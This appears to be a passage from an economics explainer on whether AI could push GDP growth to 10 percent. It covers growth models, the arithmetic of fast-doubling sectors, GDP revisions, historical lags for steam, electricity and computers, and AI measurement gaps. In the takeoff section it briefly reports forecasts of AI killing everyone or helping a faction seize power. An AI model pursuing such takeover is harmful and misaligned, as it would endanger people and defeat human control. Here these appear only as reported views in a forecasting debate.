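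Jones's second objection is much weaker against 10 percent growth. At 30 percent a year, incomes would rise about a thousandfold in 25 years, whereas average US income today is only about 100 times the minimum for survival. At 10 percent, they would rise elevenfold. He also found 30 percent growth more plausible if it lasted only a decade or so.

Recent work on productivity also favours measuring growth in amounts rather than percentages. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reached the same conclusion about constant amounts. If they are right, percentage growth in productivity tends to fall between these increases. Raising productivity growth from 1 to 2 percent would then require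 the yearly gain to double at once, and the pattern gives no reason to expect that AI will cause the next increase.

### What changes without the early data

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the early figures can show whether growth was speeding up before the Industrial Revolution. In the discussion of his essay, he suggested that growth in each era may have been irregular, with a rough upper limit. He thought climate and human evolution probably explained most population changes before farming. Roodman replied that growth accelerates whenever B is above zero, whereas Garfinkel had mainly tested Kremer's value of one. But Roodman accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes, some of which Garfinkel had traced through radiocarbon evidence on the spread of farming.

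A simple projection shows how much the early data matter. We can estimate B from the relation between growth rate and average output across the twelve periods in the first table, counting every period equally. If world growth was 3 percent in 2019 and rises with output as B implies, it will reach 10 percent about 23 ÷ B years after 2019.

| Periods used | Estimate of B | World growth reaches 10 percent |
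|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–2019 | 0.68 | 2050s |
| 1500–2019 | 0.61 | 2050s |
| 5000 BCE–1500 | 0.17 | 2150s |
| 1870–2019 | 0.23 | About 2120 |

Dropping all data from before 1500 barely changes the estimate of B, but B then describes a single event, the Industrial Revolution, and the growth that followed, rather than what seems to be a 12,000-year process. One large jump between 1700 and 1950 would produce much the same estimate as continuous acceleration.

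The early data add little support for continuous acceleration. Between 5000 BCE and 1500, growth rose from 0.06 percent to 0.13, fell to 0.04 and then rose to 0.17, while output grew more than a hundredfold. Most of the acceleration before 1500 comes from the very low figure for the first period, which depends on a guess that world population rose from 4 million to 5 million in 5,000 years. The estimate for 1870 onwards uses much better data but covers only four periods, one of which is the exceptional boom after the Second World War.

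### What this implies for growth of 10 percent

World growth would have to slightly more than triple to rise from 3 to 10 percent a year. Growth has quadrupled before, between 1700–1820 and 1870–1913. But an increase of 7 percentage points would be unprecedented, at more than twice the increase that Benjamin Jones finds in all of history. Repeating that historical increase of 3 points would bring world growth to about 6 percent and growth in the richest countries to about 5 percent.

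The gap is wider for the richest countries, where growth would have to rise fivefold, from 2 percent to 10 percent. World figures also include catch-up growth, which helped to produce the record average of 4.9 percent in 1950–1973, still less than half of 10 percent.

None of these models suggests that AI-driven growth would level off at 10 percent a year. On Roodman's curve, growth rises from 10 to 30 percent in about 12 years, and Hanson's next phase would be far faster than either rate. The long-run record is a good reason not to treat 2 percent as a permanent limit, but it does little to show how far above that AI could raise growth.

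## Why can a technology double for years before GDP shows it?

A technology whose output doubles every year can add almost nothing to GDP growth for several years, then raise it to 10 percent within about three more, because a small sector contributes little to the total even when it grows extremely fast. GDP growth also varies for many other reasons, so the early contribution would be hard to tell apart from ordinary variation.

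### The arithmetic of a small sector

The number of percentage points a sector adds to GDP growth is roughly:

growth contribution = share of GDP × real growth of the sector

If restaurants make up 4 percent of GDP and serve 5 percent more meals than last year, they add 0.2 points.

The table shows a hypothetical new technology that starts at 0.1 percent of GDP and doubles its real output every year. Its prices are assumed to move in line with other prices, so its share of GDP roughly doubles too. The starting share is an illustration, not an estimate of AI's size. In the last column, the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year.

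| Year | Share of GDP at start of year | Growth contribution (points) | Total GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.4 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.8 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 3.4% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 3.2 | 4.8% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 6.4 | 7.3% |
| 8 | 12.8% | 12.8 | 11.8% |

By the end of the fourth year, the sector's output has grown sixteenfold, but GDP growth that year is only 2.7 percent. Four years later, GDP growth is above 10 percent. In the later rows, total growth is lower than the contribution plus 2 points because GDP is also growing quickly, so the sector's true share rises a little more slowly than the doubling in the second column.

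A contribution of 1 point is barely visible, while 8 points on top of normal growth of 2 percent makes 10 percent. Going from 1 to 8 takes three doublings, since 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. More generally:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(target contribution ÷ visible contribution)

Here log₂ is the number of doublings needed to multiply by a given amount. The formula does not include the sector's starting size. If the technology had started at 0.01 percent of GDP, every row of the table would come 3.3 years later, but the step from 1 point to 8 would still take three years. If two people's estimates of such a sector's present size differ tenfold, their predicted dates for 10 percent growth therefore differ by only 3.3 doubling times.

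The doubling time matters much more. If a sector grows at a rate g, its contribution after t years is about:

starting share × g × (1 + g)^t

Output that doubles every six months grows by 300 percent a year, and output that doubles every two years grows by 41 percent.

| Doubling time | Years from 0.1% of GDP to a 1-point contribution | Share of GDP at that point | Years from 1 point to 8 points | Share of GDP at 8 points |
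|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.9 | 0.3% | 1.5 | 2.7% |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 1% | 3 | 8% |
| 2 years | 9.2 | 2.4% | 6 | 19% |

If we allow for growth in the rest of the economy, the warning times become 1.5, 3.2 and 7.0 years. A sector that doubles every six months could raise GDP growth to 10 percent a year while still making up less than 3 percent of GDP, so a small share alone is not reassuring.

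### Falling prices and displaced output

New technologies usually get cheaper, so their contribution to GDP growth rises more slowly than their output. If output doubles every year but its price halves relative to other prices, buyers still spend the same share of their money on it. A sector at 0.1 percent of GDP then adds at most about 0.1 points to GDP growth each year, however long the doubling lasts. If the relative price falls by 30 percent a year instead, the sector's share of GDP grows by 40 percent a year (2 × 0.7 = 1.4), and its contribution to growth takes about six years to rise from 1 point to 8, compared with three years if the relative price stayed constant.

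AI prices have fallen much faster than that. The computer scientist Boaz Barak estimates in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold or more a year. If the price fell tenfold and buyers used ten times as much, their spending on AI would not rise. In practice, buyers also move to newer, more expensive models, so the average price they pay falls more slowly. The three-doublings rule therefore applies to the sector's share of spending, which can double far less often than the amount of work the technology does.

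New output can also displace older output. Suppose an AI service sells $100 million of legal advice and takes $50 million of business from law firms. Until the lawyers find other work, GDP rises by only $50 million. If all new output displaced older output worth half as much, each level of net contribution would arrive one doubling later than in the table, but the step from 1 net point to 8 would still take three doublings. Displaced workers would add to GDP again once they found other work, so the delay depends on how easily people change jobs.

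### Variation and revisions in the official figures

US growth varies a great deal from quarter to quarter, even in calm periods. From 1983 to 2002, quarterly growth averaged 3.4 percent at an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow if a quarter's pace lasted a full year. Individual quarters ranged from –3.0 to 9.3 percent, according to *Reliability of the NIPA Estimates of U.S. Economic Activity* (Fixler and Grimm, 2005). The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 2.4 points. It was 5.2 points for 1999 to 2022, which includes the swings of the Covid pandemic.

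The first figures are also provisional. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, publishes its first estimate about 30 days after a quarter ends and updates it at about 60 and 90 days. It revises the figures again every autumn, and more thoroughly about every five years, as tax records and large surveys come in. The table compares first estimates from BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) with the latest ones, including a figure for late 2025 from a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

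| Quarter | First estimate of growth | Latest estimate by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| January–March 2026 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| April–June 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| July–September 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The estimates for these quarters have moved by about 0.8 points on average. Much of a revision can depend on a price index, as the latest one shows. BEA raised its estimate of investment in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because of software, largely after another agency revised its software price figures, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). Stronger consumer spending on goods also contributed to the upward revision in growth. BEA will publish its next estimate for the quarter on 23 December.

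Over a longer period, BEA (2026) found that growth estimates changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points between the first and third releases, although these changes have more than halved since 2010–2014. Later revisions are larger. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) compared first estimates for 1999–2022 with the fully revised figures and found an average difference of 1.2 points. According to BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023), early estimates correctly place growth above, near or below its trend about 78 percent of the time.

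Annual figures are more reliable because errors in different quarters partly cancel. Fixler and colleagues put the average revision to a full year's growth at about 0.4 percentage points. In the table above, the four quarters average 2.1 percent in the first estimates and 2.3 percent in the latest ones. But the first annual figure that uses the 90-day estimate for the final quarter comes out three months after the year ends.

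### How large a contribution would stand out

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how large a contribution must be before it shows up in GDP alone. If the four quarters of a year were independent, their standard deviation of 2.4 points would give annual growth a standard deviation of 1.2 points. But strong and weak quarters tend to come in runs, so 1.5 points is a more realistic assumption. Including the uncertainty from an average revision of 0.4 points brings the total to about 1.6.

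A cautious observer might wait until growth was two standard deviations above its normal rate, which would happen by chance in only about 2 percent of years. That takes an extra 3.1 percentage points of growth in a single year. Averaging over several years lowers the threshold, because chance variation tends to cancel out. But it also dilutes the signal from a doubling technology, which contributed much less in the earlier years.

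| Years of data | Contribution needed if it is the same every year | Needed in latest year, doubling every 6 months | Needed in latest year, doubling every year | Needed in latest year, doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Two | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Three | 1.8 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Waiting for a second or third year of data hardly lowers the threshold for a sector that doubles every year. If the sector doubles every six months, averaging over several years is worse than using the latest year alone. Statistical methods that give recent years more weight would bring only a modest improvement.

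Once the contribution reaches about 3 points, it needs fewer than one and a half doublings to reach 8. With three months subtracted for publication, an observer would have about five months of warning if output doubled every six months, a little over a year if it doubled every year, and about three years if it doubled every two years. These periods run to the end of the first twelve months in which the contribution averages 8 points.

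An observer who acted when growth was one standard deviation above normal would halve the threshold and get the warning one doubling earlier, but chance alone would set off this alarm in about one year in six. A recession would delay the warning, since it could easily cancel a contribution of 2 or 3 points. The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees normal growth is 2 percent and that nothing else, such as a tax cut or a rise in immigration, could explain the extra growth.

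Single quarters are much less useful. Combining their normal variation with the usual revisions gives a threshold of almost 6 points, or total growth of nearly 8 percent. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.3 percent, well short of that. According to BEA, growth had reached 4.4 percent a year earlier, then almost stopped in the next quarter.

### Counting AI workers instead of sales

Barak reaches a similar result by treating AI as an addition to the workforce. He starts from research by METR, which found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. He rounds this to six months, so ability quadruples each year. He then assumes the gain is split equally between more AI workers and better ones, so the number of new AI workers doubles every year. He calls these numbers very rough.

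The United States has about 160 million workers. Barak uses a production formula like the one given earlier for capital and labour, but with technology and capital fixed and an exponent of 0.6 on labour. Adding 10 million AI workers multiplies GDP by:

(170 ÷ 160)^0.6 ≈ 1.04

That is a gain of about 4 percent. Adding 50 million workers would raise GDP by about 18 percent, and doubling the workforce would raise it by about 50 percent. The next table applies his formula year by year, starting with 100,000 new AI workers and counting each as equal to one human worker.

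| Year | New AI workers | Total AI workers | Points added to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 million | 0.1 million | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.8 million | 1.5 million | 0.3 |
| 6 | 3.2 million | 6.3 million | 1.2 |
| 7 | 6.4 million | 12.7 million | 2.3 |
| 8 | 12.8 million | 25.5 million | 4.4 |
| 9 | 25.6 million | 51.1 million | 8.1 |
| 10 | 51.2 million | 102.3 million | 13.9 |
| 11 | 102.4 million | 204.7 million | 21.9 |

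AI workers outnumber human workers in the eleventh year. Their contribution passes 1 point in the sixth year and 8 points in the ninth, so the visible part of the change again takes three years. If each AI worker's quality also doubled every year, as Barak supposes, the AI workers' combined work would exceed that of the human workforce in the seventh year.

As in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, the most questionable assumption is that an AI worker can replace a person in any job. Barak himself accepts the weak-links limit described earlier. He estimates that automating cognitive work worth 30 percent of GDP would raise output by at most 43 percent, or about 3.6 extra points a year over a decade. That growth would show in GDP within a few years but would never reach 10 percent. A contribution of 1 or 2 points is therefore an early sign of 10 percent growth only if the technology could still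 go on to automate most of the economy.

Holding capital fixed makes the estimate too low, because firms would presumably build more offices and machines for so many new workers. But the assumption that the number of these workers doubles every year may be too optimistic. Barak calls a related assumption, that the share of tasks AI cannot do halves every six months, extremely aggressive, because it ignores the time firms need to adopt new technology.

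### Must a visible slow phase come first?

So far the doubling time has stayed constant. If AI speeds up its own development, the doubling time could shrink, and the period of moderate growth could be shorter still or disappear. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for whether this "takeoff" is slow or fast. It is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth in history. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. In that case, growth would average about 9 percent a year for eight years before becoming several times faster.

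His main argument is that a cruder version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one and usually almost as useful. So before any AI can double the economy in a year, weaker AI should be able to raise growth by a smaller but still large amount.

History gives this argument some support. For the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo checked whether world output had ever doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found only two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BCE and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BCE. The faster growth of the Industrial Revolution did follow a slower doubling of this kind. But both cases come from the period when the output figures are mostly guesses, and the record contains very few large accelerations.

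The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues, against Christiano, that if the AI part of the economy grows much faster than the rest, it has little effect on total output until it is about to overtake everything else. GDP could therefore change abruptly even if the technology progressed gradually.

Christiano replies that the answer depends on how fast AI output grows. Suppose AI can replace people completely, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output, which raises the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Over the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing and the total rose from about 1 to 2 times human output, so with a little growth in human output the economy had already doubled once. The table shows the growth in each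 year for this case and for one in which AI output quadruples every year, with human output held constant in both.

| Year | Growth if AI output triples yearly | Growth if AI output quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before the first one-year doubling | 2% | 0.6% |
| Three years before | 7% | 2% |
| Two years before | 20% | 9% |
| One year before | 50% | 33% |
| First one-year doubling | 100% | 100% |

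If AI output triples every year, the economy only just passes the test. If it quadruples, total output rises by only about 50 percent in the four years before the first year in which it doubles, and the economy fails. If AI output doubled every year, total output would never double in one year, because human output would not be growing with it. Passing the test guarantees less warning than the word "slow" suggests. In the tripling case, growth jumps from 7 percent one year to 20 percent the next, so no full year has growth near 10 percent.

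In the same reply, Christiano put the chance of failing his test at 40 to 50 percent, up from 30 percent, though mostly in cases close to the boundary. He expected several things to slow the change. People and AI would be more productive together than apart, which would make early AI more valuable. Computers and other capital would take time to build, and investment in AI could not keep growing at its recent pace. Another participant in the discussion thought AI and people would complement each other so little that the first effect hardly mattered.

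Christiano also thought the signal could stay hidden if most AI systems worked on AI research instead of selling services to the rest of the economy. He thought the most important question was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. Tens of trillions of dollars would almost certainly mean a slow takeoff by his definition. If AI earned tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counted as slow would depend heavily on how one valued the research.

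Yudkowsky expects neither the slow nor the fast takeoff pattern to appear in the data. As noted earlier, he forecasts growth of about 5 percent until AI kills everyone, with no period of extremely fast growth.

In a related criticism of GDP as a signal, Kokotajlo argues that people should care most about the point at which they lose the ability to prevent an AI catastrophe, and that it could easily come before growth speeds up. Both events would result from AI's abilities, but they may require different abilities and follow them after different delays. Raising the output of a whole economy takes AI that is cheaper than human workers in many jobs, along with new products, factories and years of construction. A single AI that cost a million dollars a day would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might still guide a political faction to power. A government or company could also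 keep its best systems to itself, or persuasive AI could make it much harder for people to agree on safety measures.

His historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still growing by less than half a percent a year. Someone watching only world output would have noticed the change too late.

Christiano replied that growth in Europe was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew about 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39 percent from 1500 to 1700, so growth in the leading region changed well before the world total showed it. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced country is a better measure than world output, and that the example supported his case less than he had thought. Christiano also expects firms to adopt AI much faster than earlier inventions, because they can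 develop and distribute AI products in months. Weaker systems might therefore raise growth before much stronger ones exist. Kokotajlo accepts that faster growth could come first, but still thinks it more likely to come too late to serve as a warning.

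## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to show in productivity figures?

Steam made its largest contribution to British productivity growth about 80 years after James Watt patented his engine. Electricity transformed American factories about 40 years after the first power stations opened, and computers clearly raised US productivity growth about 25 years after the first microprocessor. At their peaks, these technologies added about 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. None of them would have stood out by the test in the previous section, which requires about 3 extra points of GDP growth in a single year.

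### Steam

Watt patented his engine in 1769, when engines of an older design were already pumping water out of mines. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. He multiplied the growth in steam power per worker by the engines' share of national income, then added the savings from cheaper steam power. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of one horsepower, adjusted for inflation, fell from £7.9 to £4.0. With 9.7 million horsepower in use, that saved 1.8 percent of GDP, or about 0.05 percentage points a year over 40 years. Crafts made a similar calculation for railways.

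| Period | Steam horsepower at start, excluding railways | Yearly cost per horsepower at start | Points a year from stationary engines | Points a year from railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 5,000 | £33.5 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 35,000 | £20.4 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 160,000 | £20.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 490,000 | £13.4 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
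| 1870–1910 | 1.7 million | £8.0 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam power doubled five times between 1760 and 1830 but added almost nothing to growth. By 1830 it had only caught up with water power, and steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock. Crafts estimates that steam accounted for about a quarter of the growth in output per worker from 1830 to 1870.

Steam took so long mainly because Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so in many places a water wheel was still cheaper. Tin mines in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, adopted high-pressure engines early in the 19th century. Textile mills found them worthwhile only after engineers developed a better boiler in the early 1840s. High pressure cut the coal needed for a given amount of power by about 60 percent. Railways gave steam a second large market from 1830 and provided two-thirds of its peak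 contribution to productivity growth.

Steam's contribution was largest from 81 to 101 years after Watt's patent, which is why the published version, Crafts's *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), gives a lag of about a hundred years. The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as the larger factories that steadier engines made possible. Crafts thinks these also came mostly after 1850, so including them would raise the peak without moving it earlier.

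### Electricity

Thomas Edison's company began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883 (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The figures below show how electric motors then spread through American manufacturing (David, 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*; David and Wright, 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*).

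| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machinery |
|---|---|
| About 1890 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

For most of this time, factories used the new motors much as they had used the old engines. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned steel shafts that ran the length of each floor, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned even if only one machine was working, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

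Later, engineers gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The largest gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work was done instead of along a shaft, and shut down one section without stopping the rest. Builders could put up light, single-storey factories because the walls and ceilings no longer had to support heavy shafting.

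Few owners wanted to scrap a working factory to get these benefits, and power from utilities remained fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917. Many firms made the change only when they built new plants in the 1920s. Manufacturing TFP, which had grown by less than 1 percent a year for three decades, grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

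The surge in manufacturing productivity also had a second cause, a change in the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers hired more carefully and kept their workers longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to electricity and this change together, without estimating how much each contributed. If manufacturing made up about a quarter of the economy, an extra 4 percentage points of TFP growth there would have added about 1 point to growth in the whole economy, which is a rough upper limit on what electricity added through factories.

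### Computers

Businesses began buying computers in the early 1950s, and the microprocessor arrived in 1971. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity growth had slowed sharply in the early 1970s and had not recovered, even though companies were spending billions of dollars on computers. David groups the explanations for this "productivity paradox" into three: the statistics missed the gains, enthusiasts had exaggerated them, or firms needed decades to reorganise before the gains could appear.

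Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, showed that there was little to explain. From 1970 to 1992 the stock of computer hardware, adjusted for quality, grew by 27.6 percent a year, but hardware earned only 0.6 percent of business income:

0.006 × 27.6 ≈ 0.16 percentage points a year

At that rate the stock grew about 400-fold in 22 years. But computer prices fell so fast that hardware's share of income rose only from 0.3 percent in the 1970s to 0.9 percent in 1980–1992. Computers made up 2 percent of the value of business equipment and buildings in 1993, whereas railways made up about 18 percent of business capital in 1890. Even when Oliner and Sichel used the most favourable studies of what computers earned, the contribution stayed below 0.4 points. Adding software and computer staff brought it to 0.4 points for 1987–1993.

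They also made forecasts for 2003. In their three main scenarios, hardware, software and computer staff together would add 0.27 to 0.56 points a year. In a fourth "takeoff" scenario, returns on computers rose steeply and the contribution reached 0.99 points, about half of it from hardware. They doubted that a takeoff had begun, because the stock of computers was not growing unusually fast.

Business investment in computers, adjusted for quality, more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1999. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) estimates that computer hardware alone added about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in 1996–1999, more than the takeoff scenario in Oliner and Sichel's earlier work had given for 2003. Part of the difference comes from a new measure of the capital stock, which would also have made their earlier estimates somewhat larger. The paper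 attributes about two-thirds of the rise in productivity growth between the first and second halves of the 1990s to the use of information technology and more efficient production of computers.

Crafts reports their updated figures for US business:

| Percentage points a year | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' use of information technology | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| More efficient production of that technology | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
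| Total contribution | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Growth of output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Other economists disagreed about the source of the boom. Robert Gordon argued that computer manufacturers accounted for all of the improvement in the underlying productivity trend, and that other firms had gained nothing from using more computers. Michael Kiley estimated that hardware had been reducing growth since the mid-1970s because installing new systems disrupted firms' work. Oliner and Sichel thought he had exaggerated the disruption.

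*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) used one method to compare steam, electricity and information technology, and found that information technology already made a relatively large contribution to growth before 1995. Even in 1974–1990, it contributed 0.68 percentage points, more than steam ever did. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle may be why people expected so much from computers so soon.

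### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also distort the productivity figures. Statisticians count a firm's purchase of a machine as investment, which is part of GDP, but they usually count only the cost when the firm pays its own staff to retrain or redesign their work, even though this also creates something of lasting value. In the model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms are making these uncounted investments and too high when the investments later raise output. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

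Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop production work to design a new way of working. The finished design is worth 20 units and then earns a return of 20 percent, or 4 units a year.

| Year | Measured output | Hidden investment | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 104 | 0 | 104 |

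Measured output per worker falls by 10 percent in the second year and jumps by 16 percent in the fourth. Total output, including the investment, never falls and rises by only 4 percent. That rise is an ordinary return on an investment of 20 units, so true TFP has not changed. Statisticians who do not count the investment will record the extra output as TFP growth.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure if the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software is counted. If that gap built up over 40 years, official figures understated TFP growth by a little under 0.4 points a year on average. This is large compared with normal TFP growth of about 1 percent a year, but tiny compared with the 8 extra points needed for 10 percent GDP growth. To hide 8 points of growth for one year, firms would have to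 increase their uncounted investment by about 8 percent of GDP, and they would have to increase it by about as much again to hide 8 points for a second year. A J-curve could therefore hide the early effects of AI, but it could not hide 10 percent growth for long.

### What an early observer could have known

In each case, some of the most obvious evidence was misleading. The cost of steam power in Manchester hardly changed between 1800 and the late 1830s, so a mill owner could reasonably have thought that the technology was mature. Better evidence came from Cornwall, where high-pressure engines were already saving coal. According to Devine's figures, output per unit of capital in American manufacturing fell by half between 1879 and 1919, making investment in machinery look less and less worthwhile, but then rose by about 50 percent in ten years.

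Electricity's share of factory power was a more useful guide. Projecting its growth from 1899 to 1904 forward would have put it at half by about 1914, roughly five years before it reached that level. But the measure did not distinguish motors that turned old shafts from motors that made new factory layouts possible, so it was better for predicting how far electricity would spread than when it would raise productivity.

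In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) used the history of electricity to argue that computers might need more time to raise productivity. He noted that factory productivity surged only after electricity supplied half of factory power. By 1993, 47 percent of American workers used a computer at work, and productivity growth picked up within about three years. Steam roughly fits the pattern too. It came to supply more than half of Britain's stationary power soon after 1830. Its contribution to growth was ten times as large in the next two decades as in the previous three, though mainly because of railways.

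This rule of thumb gave a better warning in 1994 than Oliner and Sichel's careful forecasts. Their method measured the current contribution of computers well, but in their main forecasts they assumed that recent growth rates and returns would continue. Still, there are only three cases, each with a different measure of adoption. The share of workers who use computers also doesn't measure how much they use them or for what.

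Productivity figures led to a false alarm about computers before a lasting improvement began. In 1994 *Business Week* credited computers with a two-year surge in productivity, but Oliner and Sichel found that computing had contributed slightly less in 1992 and 1993 than its average since 1987. People therefore had good reason to be wary when a lasting improvement began around 1996. In January 2000 David still described even the more optimistic academic economists as waiting to see whether it would last. GDP alone could not have shown this much sooner. Information technology added about 1.1 percentage points a year more to growth in 1996–2001 than in 1974–1990, and an increase of that size would have to last about eight years to stand out from the normal variation in US growth.

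### Whether AI would follow the same pattern

None of these technologies raised growth in a frontier economy to near 10 percent a year. British GDP grew by 2.4 percent a year from 1831 to 1873, when steam was contributing most, and US GDP grew by just over 4 percent a year from the end of 1995 to the end of 1999.

People who expect more from AI reply that it may replace workers, whereas earlier machines mainly helped them. Earlier machines replaced many workers too, but each could do only a narrow range of tasks. The reply's strongest point is the size of the possible savings. By Crafts's figures, income from steam engines outside the railways never exceeded about 2 percent of British GDP, and income from information technology was about 6 percent of US business income in 1996–2001. Wages and other pay for work make up about 55 percent of US income. A factory owner who swapped a steam engine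 for a motor and changed nothing else could save only part of the power bill. Replacing an employee with a much cheaper AI would reduce a firm's largest cost, so the firm could gain a great deal before it had worked out how to reorganise.

That argument holds only if AI does whole jobs. If it does only parts of them, firms have to redesign the work around it, as factory owners did with electric motors, and similar delays are likely. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* predicts that most people will keep their jobs and manage teams of AI agents. It forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. Even 3 points would be well above the peak contribution of steam, electricity or computers.

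The delays shrink from 80 years to 40 to 25 if the last is counted from the microprocessor, but counting from the first computers that businesses could buy makes it about 45 years, slightly longer than the delay for electricity. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that AI will take less time again. A forecast for AI based on these delays would also depend on the starting point, which could be the first commercial uses of machine learning, ChatGPT in 2022, or the first AI that can do a whole job.

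## What do GDP statistics miss about AI?

GDP already includes most of what people and firms pay for AI, but no official table shows the total, and official price indexes probably miss much of the improvement in quality. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the US AI economy was worth about $250 billion in 2025, or 0.8 percent of GDP, and that its output grows about 27-fold a year after adjusting for quality. The dollar figure is the better guide to how soon AI could raise GDP growth, because most of the 27-fold growth comes from a price index that may be a poor measure of what the extra quality is worth to buyers.

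### Four gaps

Much of the AI that firms buy is an intermediate input, like a baker's flour, so GDP does not count it separately. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. GDP rises by $100, not $125. If the AI also made the company more productive, the gain appears in the company's profits, where nobody can separate it from gains with other causes.

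When businesses use AI to make other products, errors in measuring the AI's quality largely cancel out in total GDP. Suppose a software company uses an AI code generator that becomes twice as good at the same price, and statisticians fail to notice. They understate the AI provider's output, but they also understate how much AI the software company used, so they overstate the company's own contribution to the program's value. Total real GDP is wrong only if they also miss an improvement in the finished program.

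AI activity is also spread over many industries. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) points out that the US statistics agency BEA has no product category solely for AI, although its categories are detailed enough to separate three kinds of circular saw blade for woodworking. BEA counts AI chips with other chips, and AI models with other software, computing services and research.

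Price indexes cause a third gap. Statisticians divide spending by a price index to get real output. The index should fall when a product improves at the same price, but new products often improve faster than the index reflects. *Product Innovations, Price Indices, and the Mismeasurement of Economic Performance* found that the real price of CT scanners fell by an average of 55 percent a year in their first decade, while a simple price index rose substantially. BEA adjusts software prices for quality, but government agencies do not yet collect prices specifically for AI products.

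GDP counts services at their price, so it misses the benefit people get from free ones. If someone uses a free chatbot to fill in a tax form instead of paying an accountant $200, GDP falls by $200 even though the form still gets done. Some economists want to measure this benefit by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a free product. The answers would show how much people benefit from AI, but adding them to GDP would produce a broader measure than the one used in forecasts of 10 percent growth.

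### From electricity to AI GDP

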